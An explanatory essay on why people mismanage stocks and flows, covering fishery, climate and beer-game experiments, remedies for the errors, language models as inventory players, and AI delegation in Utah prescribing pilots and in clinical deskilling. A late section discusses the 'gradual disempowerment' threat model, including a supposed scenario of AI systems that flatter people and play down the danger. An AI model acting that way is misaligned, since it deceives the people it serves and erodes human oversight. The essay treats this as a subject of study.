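Erling Moxnes's *Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons* (1998) used a simulation to test whether people would overfish even when they managed a fishery alone. Overfishing is usually explained by the tragedy of the commons, which the ecologist Garrett Hardin named in 1968. Someone who buys another boat keeps everything it catches, while everyone who fishes shares the loss from a smaller stock. A sole owner bears the full loss and so doesn't have this reason to overfish. According to Strohhecker, in *Illuminating the Logic of Stock Management Failure*, 74 per cent of Moxnes's participants, starting with an untouched stock of fish, bought too many vessels.

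A simplified fishery, with invented numbers, shows how a sole owner can make this mistake. Suppose the water can support 1 million tonnes of fish, and a stock of S million tonnes grows each year by

growth = 0.4 × S × (1 − S)

The unfished stock doesn't grow because it is already at its maximum size (S = 1). Growth is fastest at half a million tonnes, when the stock adds 100,000 tonnes a year, which is the most anyone can catch year after year. If each vessel catches 0.1 per cent of the stock annually, the owner needs 200 vessels to catch that much at this stock size.

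In the first year, when fish are plentiful, 200 vessels catch 200,000 tonnes and 300 vessels catch 300,000. An owner who judges by that year's results will want the larger fleet. But 300 vessels eventually reduce the stock to 250,000 tonnes and catch only 75,000 a year, a quarter less than 200 vessels would catch in the long run. The owner has paid for 50% more vessels to catch fewer fish, and may not notice until the vessels are fishing.

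If people were just unsure how many vessels to buy, we would expect about as many to buy too few as too many. The 74 per cent suggests a bias towards buying too many. Giving one owner exclusive rights to a fishery would remove the conflict Hardin described but would not correct this mistake.

### A climate game with and without an explanation

The climate game of Sewell and colleagues, in which players set growth targets for an economy that warming gradually damages, has the same pattern of early success and later decline. Its rule for the economy is:

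change in the economy = growth target − (damage constant × warming × size of the economy)

Players could set targets between −5 and +5. Once the damage in the second term exceeded 5, the economy shrank whatever they did. The best strategy was to keep the target at about 2.25 for most of the game and raise it only towards the end.

The 212 participants were Australian students and American adults recruited online. About half were not told how the three numbers on their screen were connected. On average, their economies grew quickly and then declined, whereas those of the informed players kept growing. The same happened when the story was about bacteria instead of the climate, so political views about global warming can't explain the difference.

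The uninformed players failed for a different reason than Sterman's investors, who could see how their system worked and still managed it badly. A player who doesn't know that growth causes warming, or that warming harms growth, lacks the information needed to expect a delay, and so has not misjudged one.

Some of the informed players may have succeeded simply by following advice rather than by understanding the connections. Their instructions explained the connections but also warned that "it is advisable to keep CO2 concentration from escalating too high". Sewell and colleagues acknowledge that the text might have biased people towards low targets, and propose testing an instruction to start low that gives no reason. They think players given no reason would abandon the advice once they found that higher targets brought faster growth.

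### Familiarity, stakes and difficulty

The investment players had no relevant experience, because nobody runs all the world's producers of capital for seventy years. Sterman argued that real managers often have little more experience, because investment cycles can last longer than a career, and he pointed to the recurring booms and busts in property and commodities. But many firms share those markets, and each can be right to treat demand as outside its control, even though together they produce the cycle. Sterman compared this to the tragedy of the commons. Cycles in real markets are therefore weaker evidence of individual misperception than cycles in a game where one player controls everything.

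The stakes were also small. Sewell and colleagues paid their online participants a flat $3. The students who managed Paich and Sterman's firms couldn't go bankrupt, so they could keep losing money after a real firm's lenders would have stopped them. This could bias the results either way, because some players may have been careless, but they also got the chance to recover.

Players may also understand that a system has delays and feedback but be unable to work out how to respond. *The effects of feedback format on dynamic decision making* (2002) compared two ways of displaying results to players and examined the reasons they gave for their decisions. The players knew about the complications but could not cope with them under either format. Poor results can therefore come from the difficulty of the calculation as well as from misunderstanding the system. Sterman also thought the optimal path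 in his investment game was too hard for players to compute. His stronger evidence that they misunderstood the system is that they ordered as though their orders had no effect on demand.

### Do paper tasks predict how people manage a stock?

Researchers often assume that people manage stocks badly because they don't understand accumulation. Strohhecker tested this with 79 business students in Frankfurt in 2009 and 2010. The students first managed the production of a pump part for 26 simulated weeks. They then answered five accumulation tasks on paper, including versions of the bathtub, shop and factory problems, and scored 49 per cent on average. They earned money for good results on both parts, an average of €9.68 for about 50 minutes.

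The game began with 4,000 parts in the warehouse, none in production, and customers ordering 1,000 a week. A batch took three weeks to make and reached the warehouse in the fourth. A student who thought about the flows would see that the stock covered only about four weeks of sales and that production had to start at once, even though the warehouse looked full. Late deliveries drove customers away, and good service attracted more orders.

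Strohhecker compared the 72 usable games with two rules that need no skill. Producing whatever customers had ordered that week would have cost €146,905 in total, and 33 students did worse. Producing 1,000 parts a week until week 22 would have cost €180,110, and 27 did worse. These are fairer benchmarks than an optimum, since any student could have followed either rule from the first week.

Students with higher paper scores had lower costs in the game, but the correlation was only −0.31, so paper scores accounted for about 10 per cent of the variation in cost. With 72 students, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.08 to −0.51.

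Strohhecker then controlled for intelligence, measured by a test from the school's entrance assessment, and for grades in economics and business courses, which he had for 63 students. The estimated effect of understanding accumulation, on the same scale, fell to −0.10 and was no longer significant. Clever students may do well on both kinds of task even if understanding accumulation doesn't help them in the game.

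The second result is too imprecise to show that understanding accumulation is useless. The estimate is compatible with anything from about −0.37 to +0.18, which includes the original −0.31. The paper scores also overlapped with intelligence and grades, so their effects are hard to separate. If general intelligence helps people in the game partly by helping them understand accumulation, adjusting for intelligence removes some of the effect that Strohhecker wanted to measure.

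One would expect a modest link between the two kinds of task, because the pump game also required students to anticipate lost customers and to weigh the cost of each batch against the cost of storage, skills that none of the paper tasks tested. People can also learn to control a system without getting better at describing it. In a 1978 experiment that Sterman cites, Donald Broadbent and Ben Aston had people manage a model of the British economy. With practice they controlled it better, but their accounts of how the economy worked hardly changed.

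## Training, practice, discussion and decision aids

A remedy may help people manage a stock without improving how they reason about one on paper, or the reverse. Some simple remedies have done little for either. Sterner and colleagues explained the atmosphere to their participants by comparing it to a bathtub, but this hardly raised scores. Cronin and colleagues told students only whether their answers were right or wrong, and the students may have found the correct answer by elimination.

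### A course in system dynamics

Sterman had reasons to doubt that even a full course would help. Students who had taken calculus did badly on these tasks, and people often keep making errors about probability after formal training in statistics. In autumn 2008, he tested the students in his introductory course at MIT (Sterman, 2010, *Does formal system dynamics training improve people's understanding of accumulation?*). By the ninth class, they had spent two 80-minute sessions on stocks and flows, read the textbook chapters and done one assignment.

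On the first day, 255 students answered the usual questions about people in a shop, and 51 per cent correctly identified when the most people were there, while 38 per cent identified when the fewest were. In the ninth class, a week after the stock-flow assignment was due, 166 of them did a different task, so that they could not simply remember their earlier answers. They used one of the eight pairs of flows that Cronin and colleagues had devised to draw how the number of people in a shop changed over time. Sterman compared their drawings with those of the 282 students who had done the same task on the first day of the previous year's course.

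| Flows shown | Correct before the course (2007 class) | Correct after eight classes (2008 class) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant net flow | 79% | 85% |
| Net flow changing in a straight line | 54% | 85% |
| Net flow changing along a curve | 36% | 59% |
| All drawings | 54% | 75% |

After the teaching, errors fell by nearly half. The share of all students who copied the shape of a flow fell more steeply, from 33 to 13 per cent, though copying still accounted for half of the remaining errors. The S-shaped inflow was the hardest version both times, but the share of students who drew its stock correctly rose from 19 to 40 per cent.

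These figures come from different classes, so they can't show how much any one student improved. The two classes were alike in age, work experience and field of study, and the students who stayed on the course had done no better on the first day than those who left, so selection probably doesn't explain a gap this large. But the 2008 class had already seen a shop problem on the first day, and they took the second test in a room where stocks and flows had been discussed for weeks, which is a strong cue to think about accumulation. Sterman acknowledged that nobody knew whether the students would recognise a stock outside the classroom, or how long the improvement would last.

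Nine in ten of these students had played the beer game, most of them about a year earlier. Playing it made no detectable difference to their scores, but the study had so few non-players that it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

The earlier training studies that Sterman reviews had mixed results. After one 90-minute lesson, average scores on the simplest bathtub task rose from 36 to 54 per cent, but about a third of the students did not take the second test, and they may have been the weaker ones. In 2005, Pala and Vennix gave students on system dynamics courses three of the standard tasks before and after teaching. Their scores on the shop task improved more than those of a research methods class that did not cover stocks. Their scores on the CO2 task did not improve significantly, and they did worse on the factory task after the course than before it.

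### Twenty beer games

In *Learning in Dynamic Decision Making*, Fu and Gonzalez (2006) found that people improved at the beer game with practice. Twenty people each played 20 games of 52 weeks as the distributor, while computer programs ran the other three firms. The average cost fell from $372 in the first game to $153 in the eleventh and $91 in the last. Fu and Gonzalez were testing the view, which they attribute to Sterman, that people lack the mental equipment to understand systems with delays and feedback. Sterman's own conclusion from the beer game was narrower, that players who blame the customer may not learn from their results, but his players had only one game each.

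Half of the players thought aloud during those three games. In the first game, they talked mostly about the wholesaler's latest order and their own stock. The supply line made up about 5 per cent of the information they mentioned in that game and about a quarter in the last. By then they had also begun to plan ahead, which they had hardly done at first.

People can therefore learn to account for beer they have ordered but not yet received, so the most pessimistic view is wrong. But these players had an easier system to learn than Sterman's. The program running the wholesaler passed on the orders it received unchanged, even when beer came late, so a player's mistakes did not lead to larger orders later. A player who blamed the customer for changes in demand would have been right. Practice taught these people to handle a delay, but it gave them no chance to discover that they were causing the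 swings themselves.

Demand also followed the same pattern in every game. It went from 4 cases to 8, back to 4, down to 2 and back to 4, with the timing of each change shifted by up to two weeks. After 19 games, a player could predict the next change from memory. Paich and Sterman's students had similarly learned roughly how large their market would be. Neither experiment ended with a test on a new demand pattern or a different market, which would have shown how much of the improvement carried over to new conditions.

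### Displays and simulators

Fu and Gonzalez gave another 20 people a simpler screen. It showed the player's own stock, the supply line, the wholesaler's orders and the demand reaching the retailer, but left out the costs and most of the information about the other firms. The first game cost these players $218 on average, 41 per cent less than it cost people with the full screen. By about the tenth game the two groups did equally well. Players with the simpler screen seem not to have had to work out what to ignore.

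Croson and Donohue, by contrast, got steadier orders by giving players more information, in the form of a chart of everyone's stock. The results probably differed because of who the other players were. A human wholesaler who is running out of beer is likely to place a large order soon, so it helps to see her stock. Fu and Gonzalez's programs ordered the same amount regardless of their stock. A designer therefore has to know how a system works before deciding what information to remove from the screen.

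An interactive simulator calculates the accumulation for its users, who choose the flows and watch the stock change. They can see immediately when a prediction was wrong, but seeing the stock is not enough by itself. Sterman's investment players and the uninformed players in Sewell and colleagues' climate game could all see the numbers and still did badly. The MIT course also used a simulator, in which students managed an airline, but that was the fifth assignment and students had completed only four before the second test, so it can't have contributed to the improvement.

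### Comparing two problems

Comparing two examples can help people notice a structure the examples share. Gonzalez and Wong (2011), in *Understanding stocks and flows through analogy*, tried this with 63 people. Each received two problems with identical graphs, one about a bank account and one about a water tank. Written instructions took them through the rule of accumulation step by step. They sketched both stocks, wrote down what the problems had in common, and then did the shop task.

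About half of them practised on problems in which the stock rose and then fell, as it does in the shop. Of this group, 66 per cent correctly identified the minute when the shop was fullest, and 72 per cent the minute when it was emptiest. The figures for the others were 42 and 39 per cent. The difference for the fullest minute falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, although the paper marks it as significant.

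Nearly all the benefit came from people whose practice graphs were essentially the same as the shop's.

| Practice graphs | People | Fullest minute | Emptiest minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look like the shop's, stock rises then falls | 20 | 75% | 80% |
| Look like the shop's, stock behaves differently | 18 | 39% | 33% |
| Look different, stock rises then falls | 12 | 50% | 58% |
| Look different, stock behaves differently | 13 | 46% | 46% |

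People in the top row could have recognised the graph and remembered where the stock had peaked. When the graph looked different and people had to apply the idea themselves, practice with the right kind of stock made little or no difference, though the groups were too small to rule out a moderate benefit.

In a second experiment with 83 people, the two practice problems had different graphs in three of the four conditions, and both had the same graph as the shop problem in the fourth. Practising on stocks that rose and fell like the shop's made no significant difference overall. It seemed to help the 25 people who had sketched the practice stocks wrongly. Of the 12 whose practice stocks behaved like the shop's, 8 then found the minute when the shop was fullest, compared with 3 of the 13 whose practice stocks behaved differently. Gonzalez and Wong see this as evidence that comparison helps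 people who haven't grasped the idea. But the difference was reversed among those who had sketched the stocks correctly (19 out of 30, compared with 22 out of 28), so the result for the smaller group may be due to chance.

The practice sketches also show that instructions can achieve little. The text contained everything people needed to draw the two stocks, but 38 per cent of participants in the first experiment drew neither correctly. Most people who made mistakes copied the shape of a flow.

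### Talking it through

People have little reason to question an answer they find obvious. *Correct Me if I'm Wrong* (2018) tested whether other people could lead them to doubt it. The 141 participants, staff and students at the University of Western Australia, read that CO2 would rise from 400 to 420 ppm and level off by 2100. They chose which of four graphs of emissions and absorption would produce this pattern, and typed a reason. At this stage, 44 per cent chose correctly.

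They then had ten minutes to reconsider, either alone or in an anonymous online chat with one or three others. People in the chats could read one another's answers and reasons, and each pair or group had to agree on an answer. Afterwards, everyone in a chat could also say what they would have chosen themselves.

| Condition | Right at first, individually | Right after ten minutes | Right afterwards, individually |
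|---|---|---|---|
| Alone (21 people) | 38% | 38% | – |
| Pairs (20) | 53% | 65% | 53% |
| Groups of four (20) | 41% | 75% | 61% |

The improvement was clear for groups of four, but for pairs it could easily be due to chance. The people working alone had instructions to be sceptical and consider other arguments, but 80 per cent of them typed nothing.

The reasons participants typed help explain what discussion added. Before the discussion, 21 per cent of participants matched patterns, but 28 per cent mentioned both emissions and absorption and related them wrongly. Some thought, for example, that CO2 would stay level if the gap between the two stayed the same. Such a mistake is hard to notice in one's own reasoning, but others can check it once it is written down. In one group, a participant argued that CO2 would fall once emissions came close to absorption, and two others replied that it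 would keep rising as long as emissions exceeded absorption.

The researchers argue that the groups did more than adopt the answer of a member who already knew it, but their counts are inconclusive. Fifteen of the 20 groups included someone who had chosen the right graph at the start, and 15 groups ended with the right answer. Among the pairs, 15 included such a person and 13 ended with the right answer. Two groups succeeded without such a member, but they might have guessed, since there were only four graphs to choose from.

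Either way, discussion changed some people's individual answers as well as the group's. But people answered the same question again minutes later, so a member who remembered which graph the group had chosen would also count as having improved. Support for acting now on climate change rose from 69 to 81 per cent over the whole session, but people who got the task right were not significantly more likely to favour acting now.

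### Language models as players and advisers

People who find accumulation hard might leave it to an AI model. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Graduate-Level System Dynamics Exams* (2026), Çetiner, Yücel and Barlas gave three models the midterm and final exams from a course at Boğaziçi University in Istanbul. ChatGPT 5.2 scored 78 on the midterm and 72 on the final, and Gemini 3 scored 76 on both. The 28 students averaged 67 and 59. DeepSeek scored below the class average on the midterm and above it on the final.

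The models did worst, relative to the students, on a midterm question that involved drawing a stock from its flows and a net flow from its stock. ChatGPT scored 80 per cent, Gemini 60 and DeepSeek 13, while the students averaged 91. The models often described the curve in words instead of drawing it, and the descriptions were mostly reasonable. Their low marks therefore reflect trouble with drawing more than with accumulation, much like those of Fischer and Degen's participants. The students' average also shows that people can do well on a stock-flow problem when they have studied for one and expect it.

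Answering exam questions is different from managing a stock. In *AIM-Bench* (2025), GPT-4.1 and a version of Gemini 2.5 avoided common human errors in a problem where a seller places a single order to meet uncertain demand, but did poorly at avoiding the bullwhip effect.

Newer models have done better in the beer game, though not reliably. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model run all four firms and compared the costs with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students. GPT-4o mini's costs were roughly double the students'. Costs were 33 per cent lower than the students' with its successor, GPT-5 mini, and 77 per cent lower with Qwen-3 4B, a small model.

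GPT-5 mini's costs averaged 3,927 over 30 identical games but reached 8,644 in the worst one, well above the students' average. Taking the most common answer from 10 or 100 attempts at each decision did not make the games more consistent. Long and colleagues conclude that the models lack a stable ordering policy, since they overreact to backlogs and neglect the supply line. Capping each firm's budget stopped panic orders and cut GPT-5 mini's costs by 25 per cent.

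In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) repeated Croson and Donohue's version of the game, which uses random demand. The table gives the median variance of orders, alongside the student results from Katok and Hyndman's replication.

| Players | See only their own stock | See everyone's stock |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 23.1 | 20.7 |
| GPT-5 | 13.9 | 11.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.7 | 11.1 |
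| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.3 | 9.5 |
| Students, Dallas | 20.5 | 17.6 |
| Students, Madison | 30.9 | 19.8 |

The reasoning models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, ordered more steadily than the students, but all four models still amplified demand. Information about everyone's stock helped all four, but Long and colleagues found that stock and supply-line information often made their models' swings worse. The benefit may therefore depend on the model or the pattern of demand.

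These results will date quickly because each generation of models can improve so much on the last, but the problem persisted as of November 2026. In *MANGO Arena* (2026), agents built on DeepSeek, GLM and Luna all amplified demand in a disrupted supply chain. DeepSeek and Luna ordered nothing in 39 to 60 per cent of their decisions and then bought in bulk, although placing an order cost nothing.

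A model that orders stock erratically by itself may still give useful advice. Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, had 69 people each play three inventory games, with a different kind of help each time, and scored them on profit.

| Who decided | Score |
|---|---|
| Standard ordering formula | 0.38 |
| Person, advised by the formula | 0.47 |
| Language model, advised by the formula | 0.48 |
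| Language model, with a person's guidance every four periods | 0.46 |
| Person, advised by the language model | 0.53 |

People did best when they read the model's recommendation and reasoning and then placed the order themselves. The model detected changes in demand better than the formula did but sometimes failed to account for outstanding orders. People could intervene when it failed to detect a missing delivery. Nobody played without advice, so the experiment doesn't show how much either kind of help improved on unaided judgement. Baek and colleagues also didn't test whether people ordered better after the advice stopped.

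### Size, durability and transfer

Researchers measured the remedies' effects on different scales, so the effects can't be ranked by size alone. The table lists each effect with the conditions under which it was measured.

| Remedy | Without it, or before | With it, or after | When measured | On what task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-term course | 54% correct | 75% correct | A week after the assignment deadline | New drawing task, familiar shop story |
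| Twenty beer games | $372 | $91 | During practice | Same game, similar demand |
| Simpler screen | $372 | $218 | First game | Same game |
| Comparing problems (first experiment) | 42% and 39% correct | 66% and 72% correct | Immediately | Shop task, often with a graph already seen |
| Discussion in fours | 41% correct | 61% correct individually | Immediately | Same question |
| Language model's advice instead of a formula's | 0.47 | 0.53 | While advice was available | Same kind of game |

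Practice produced the largest change, cutting costs by three-quarters, but it took more than a thousand decisions in a system that stayed the same. Practice therefore suits a warehouse manager better than a voter or a minister, who may face a particular problem only once. For them, discussion looks more promising, since ten minutes of it raised individual scores by about as much as half a term of teaching. But discussion needs someone in the group who can explain the right answer, and many groups would have no such member if few people in the population can.

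The course provides the strongest evidence of teaching a general skill, because the test differed from the exercises. But Pala and Vennix's results for the factory and CO2 tasks suggest that the skill may not transfer widely. Sterman proposed following students for years after a course and giving them everyday problems that involve stocks, without hinting at what the problems tested.

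## Whether AI delegation builds up like a stock

The experiments used systems with known stocks and flows. AI delegation may not be such a system, and if it isn't, the experimental results would not apply to it. "Delegation" can mean either the act of handing work to an AI system, which is a flow, or all the work AI systems now do as a result, which may be a stock.

Sterman identifies stocks by imagining a snapshot of a system and asking what could be counted in it. The prescriptions an AI system issues each month are a flow, but the kinds of prescription it is allowed to issue are a stock, because someone could count them at any moment. At least three quantities pass this test.

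| Stock | Inflow | Outflow | Main delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated decisions: kinds of decision that take effect before a person reviews the case | Kinds of decision newly handed over | Kinds of decision returned to people | Trial periods, and the time mistakes take to show |
| Unaided skill: people who can still do the work without AI | People who finish training or regain practice | Retirement, job changes and loss of practice | Years of training |
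| Dependent arrangements: procedures and contracts that assume AI does the work | New contracts and rewritten procedures | Expiry, cancellation and further rewriting | Contract terms, and the time needed to rebuild an old procedure |

The stocks affect one another. An organisation can return a decision to people only if it still has people who can make it and a procedure that gives them time to do so.

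### An invented example

In this invented example, an organisation starts with no decisions delegated to AI. It hands over 100 kinds of decision in the first year, then 80, 60, 40 and 20 in the next four years, and takes back 10 kinds each year.

| Year | Handed over | Taken back | Net flow | Total delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | +90 | 90 |
| 2 | 80 | 10 | +70 | 160 |
| 3 | 60 | 10 | +50 | 210 |
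| 4 | 40 | 10 | +30 | 240 |
| 5 | 20 | 10 | +10 | 250 |

New handovers fall by 80 per cent, but the total rises every year. A manager who saw only the new handovers and used the correlation heuristic would think the organisation was relying less on AI. If the organisation handed over nothing more after year 5 and still took back 10 a year, it would need 25 years to take everything back.

But the outflow matters as much as the inflow. Suppose instead that the organisation took back a tenth of the previous year's total each year. The totals would be 100, 170, 213, 232 and 229, so delegation would peak in year 4. Someone who knew only the number of new handovers could not tell the two cases apart.

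### Many small transfers

Delegation to AI might also accumulate across a whole society. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that many small transfers to AI could add up to a permanent loss of human influence, without any sudden takeover. They focus on the economy, culture and the state, which serve people's interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people's labour and cooperation. A government that depends on its citizens for taxes and soldiers has a reason to educate them and avoid antagonising them. That reason is weaker when oil revenue funds the government, and would be similarly weak if taxes on AI profits did.

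Nobody has to intend this outcome. Firms that keep close human oversight may lose to competitors that don't, and states face similar pressure from their rivals. Firms can then use their profits to influence laws and public opinion, so a loss of human influence over the economy spreads to politics. Kulveit and colleagues describe the result as "the cumulative effect of many smaller shifts". They add that the economy might be growing quickly at the same time, which would hide the change.

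The argument depends on feedback as well as accumulation. In the invented example, handovers were shrinking and the organisation could always take decisions back. Kulveit and colleagues instead expect each transfer to encourage others and weaken people's means of reversing them, so that the inflow grows with the stock and the outflow shrinks towards zero. They support this with reasoning and historical parallels. They do not measure either flow, but they propose measures such as the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and the amount of money AI spends unsupervised.

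*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay responding to the paper, disputes several of these steps. Its author accepts that most people could lose influence once the economy no longer needs their work, but doubts that everyone would. Humans would still own the capital and receive the income from AI, and power would end up with a small number of owners and officials. Truthful, well-aligned AI systems could warn those few people of threats to their position and help them agree on a response. The author also thinks handing decisions to such systems could be an improvement, since people are often selfish and incompetent.

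The essay also objects that the change would be gradual, so people would understand it better once it had begun and could respond then, with AI's help. Like the case for waiting on climate change, this argument depends on people being able to reduce the stock soon after they decide to. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they could, because the process may undermine the usual ways of correcting course. The essay's author replies that if everybody were losing power, they would all have an extremely strong incentive to stop it.

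The essay's author also tries to make the strongest case for the paper's view, using a scenario in which about 20 AI companies and several rival powers compete, and most people come to prefer AI systems that flatter them and play down the danger. The author found this case more convincing than expected. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how well aligned AI systems will be and how quickly people could take decisions back. Evidence on the second question is only beginning to appear and comes from fairly small cases.

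### Use at work

The best regularly collected data are on how many people use AI. Gallup surveys American employees about their AI use, and the table combines its August 2026 results with earlier ones from two articles by Gallup's Andy Kemp, *AI Use at Work Rises* and *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*.

| Survey | A few times a year or more | A few times a week or more | Daily |
|---|---|---|---|
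| Second quarter of 2025 | 40% | 19% | 8% |
| August 2025 | 45% | 23% | 10% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 46% | – | – |
| February 2026 | 50% | 28% | 13% |
| August 2026 | 53% | 32% | 16% |

The share of employees who use AI at all rose by 5 percentage points in the six months to February 2026 and by 3 points in the next six. Growth slowed while the share kept rising, as in the invented example. The slowdown is small enough that rounding and sampling error might account for much of it, and the share who use AI daily rose by 3 points in both periods.

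The number of users is a stock, and these surveys measure only its net change. A rise of 3 percentage points could mean that 3 per cent of employees started using AI and nobody stopped, or that 10 per cent started and 7 per cent stopped. The second pattern would suggest that people can give up AI fairly easily.

Using AI is also very different from delegating decisions to it. About two in five of the August 2026 users used it less often than a few times a week, and an employee who asks a chatbot to tidy up an email has delegated very little. The nearest figure for arrangements that depend on AI is the 41 per cent of employees who told Gallup in February 2026 that their organisation had integrated AI to improve its practices, which Kemp reports was 3 points higher than in the previous quarter. But an organisation can integrate a tool without coming to rely on it, and Gallup's *AI and Workplace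 Productivity* reports that the benefits seem to be concentrated more in individual tasks than in wider workplace systems.

### Permission to prescribe

Utah's medical pilots show delegated decisions more clearly because the state publishes the terms. In October 2026, the state approved a system from Nolla Health that writes initial prescriptions for acne, with three stages of review by physicians (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

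ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the pilot's stages. For the first 100 patients, a doctor must approve each prescription before it is issued. For the next 500, the AI issues prescriptions without prior approval, and a doctor reviews them daily. After that, doctors review only a weekly sample. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives a different timetable, in which two doctors approve each prescription at first, weekly reviews follow, and doctors eventually check a monthly sample of at least 10 per cent.

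On either timetable, when acne prescriptions count as delegated depends on the definition. Under the definition used here, they join the stock at the second stage, because patients receive the prescription before a doctor sees the case. If prescriptions didn't count as delegated while doctors still reviewed every case, even afterward, they would join only when sampling began.

The Utah Office of AI Policy says pilots move out of close supervision "on evidence, not on schedule". In one pilot, an AI system from Legion Health renews psychiatric prescriptions. The office says a doctor must review the first 250 requests in advance and agree with more than 98 per cent of the decisions. For the next 1,000 requests, a doctor reviews the decisions afterwards and must agree with more than 99 per cent before the pilot moves to monthly samples.

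These stages should reveal common mistakes but may miss rare ones. If one decision in 1,000 contained a serious error, the first 250 decisions would have a 78 per cent chance of containing none, and all 1,250 would have a 29 per cent chance. A kind of decision can therefore enter the stock well before anyone discovers its rare errors.

AI delegation also has a supply line, made up of systems that have been authorised but are not yet in use. When Utah announced the Nolla pilot, it had also authorised an AI system for routine refills and another that designs pelvic floor therapy. ASCO AI in Oncology noted that neither had started, so a count of the pilots in operation would miss both.

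The outflow, meaning work taken back from AI, can be fast. After a critical failure or a severe harm to a patient, a company running a pilot like Nolla's must report it within 24 hours and go back to having people review every prescription. The state can end any agreement at any time, and each lasts at most 12 months unless the office extends it, which it can do twice. The state has already removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide, from the list of those whose prescriptions a company called Doctronic may renew.

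Officials may not use their power to take decisions back, though. In April 2026, the state's Medical Licensing Board strongly recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The office's answers, which also cover the newer Nolla pilot, still list Doctronic as a current pilot, but with stricter conditions. To move to the next stage, Doctronic now needs 250 prescriptions for each group of medicines, rather than 250 in total.

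### Whether people lose the skill

Returning a decision to people is a quick remedy only if they can still make it well. The best-known evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* examined experienced doctors whose clinics had introduced AI to help detect these growths. When working without AI, the doctors found an adenoma in 28.4 per cent of procedures before its introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards, a drop of about a fifth.

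The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so something other than AI may have changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned of this in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, concludes that the evidence does not establish how large or lasting such effects are. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls the finding part of "a contested first signal" and notes that an earlier randomised trial found no benefit from this kind of AI.

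A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), had a different result. It followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 procedures before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. The table shows the share of procedures in which the doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

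| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After its removal, neither group differed significantly from where it had started. The apparent lasting gain in the 36.3 per cent figure disappeared when Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between the doctors, some of whom did only a few procedures in the last phase.

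This does not rule out a loss of skill among experienced doctors. Their results are compatible with a true rate after AI of about 23 to 31 per cent, and a fall to 23 per cent would be almost as large as the one Budzyń and colleagues found. These doctors also found no more growths with AI than without it, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose skill.

The two studies also tested doctors at different times. Budzyń and colleagues tested them on procedures without AI while they were still using it on other patients. Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors who had stopped using it, and suggest that the loss may be temporary. If so, unaided skill recovers quickly once people practise it again, and a hospital that withdrew the tool would soon return to its old standard.

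Experiments with other tasks have found short-term losses. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu, Christian and Dumbalska ran randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematics and reading. AI improved people's results while they had it, but they did worse and were more likely to give up once it was removed. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles also did worse once it was gone, though they may have been weaker at puzzles to begin with.

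AI may also stop beginners from acquiring a skill, which reduces the inflow instead of increasing the outflow. *Brainrot* (2026) describes a study by Shen and Tamkin of 52 novice software engineers. Those with AI help understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, especially if they had used the AI passively.

#### When skill and delegation affect each other

Several researchers have modeled mathematically how such losses might become permanent. In the model in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026), skill grows with practice and decays without it. If a person always delegates the same share of the work, their skill settles at a single level. If they delegate more as the AI outperforms them, they end up with either high skill and little delegation or low skill and a lot of delegation. Someone slightly better than the AI keeps doing the work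 and stays in practice, while someone slightly worse delegates it and falls further behind.

*The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a similar model and compares it with data on endoscopy, education, navigation and aviation. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model uses a different rate of forgetting for each case. For endoscopy the rate is 2 per cent a week, which gives a 21 per cent decline after 12 weeks (1 − e^(−0.02 × 12)), the same as the drop in the Lancet study. A rate chosen to fit one decline cannot show whether the skill would return. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026), which presents another model, calls irreversible decline caused by AI "a modeling hypothesis and an open empirical question".

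The number of skilled people could fall even if no one forgot anything. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to invest less in training for work they think AI will soon do, before AI can do it. Because training takes years, the effect would be easy to miss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a profession has 300 members and training takes five years. Each year 10 members retire and 10 trainees replace them. If the profession stops admitting trainees, it will still have 300 members five years later, because people already in training will keep replacing those who retire. After that it will lose 10 members a year.

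The profession stays at 300 members for five years because earlier trainees are still finishing. After seven years it has 280 members and starts admitting trainees again, but they take five years to qualify, and by then only 230 members are left. Of the 70 members lost, 50 leave after the profession has corrected its mistake. The colonoscopy studies can't show this kind of loss because they measured how well individual doctors worked, not how many people were entering the profession.

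### Where the comparison fails

Delegation can grow without any recorded handover, unlike the water in a tub, which can enter only through the tap. A doctor who must approve every AI prescription may stop reading them closely after a few hundred good ones. An AI system may also make decisions that nobody made before, such as setting a separate price for each of a shop's customers.

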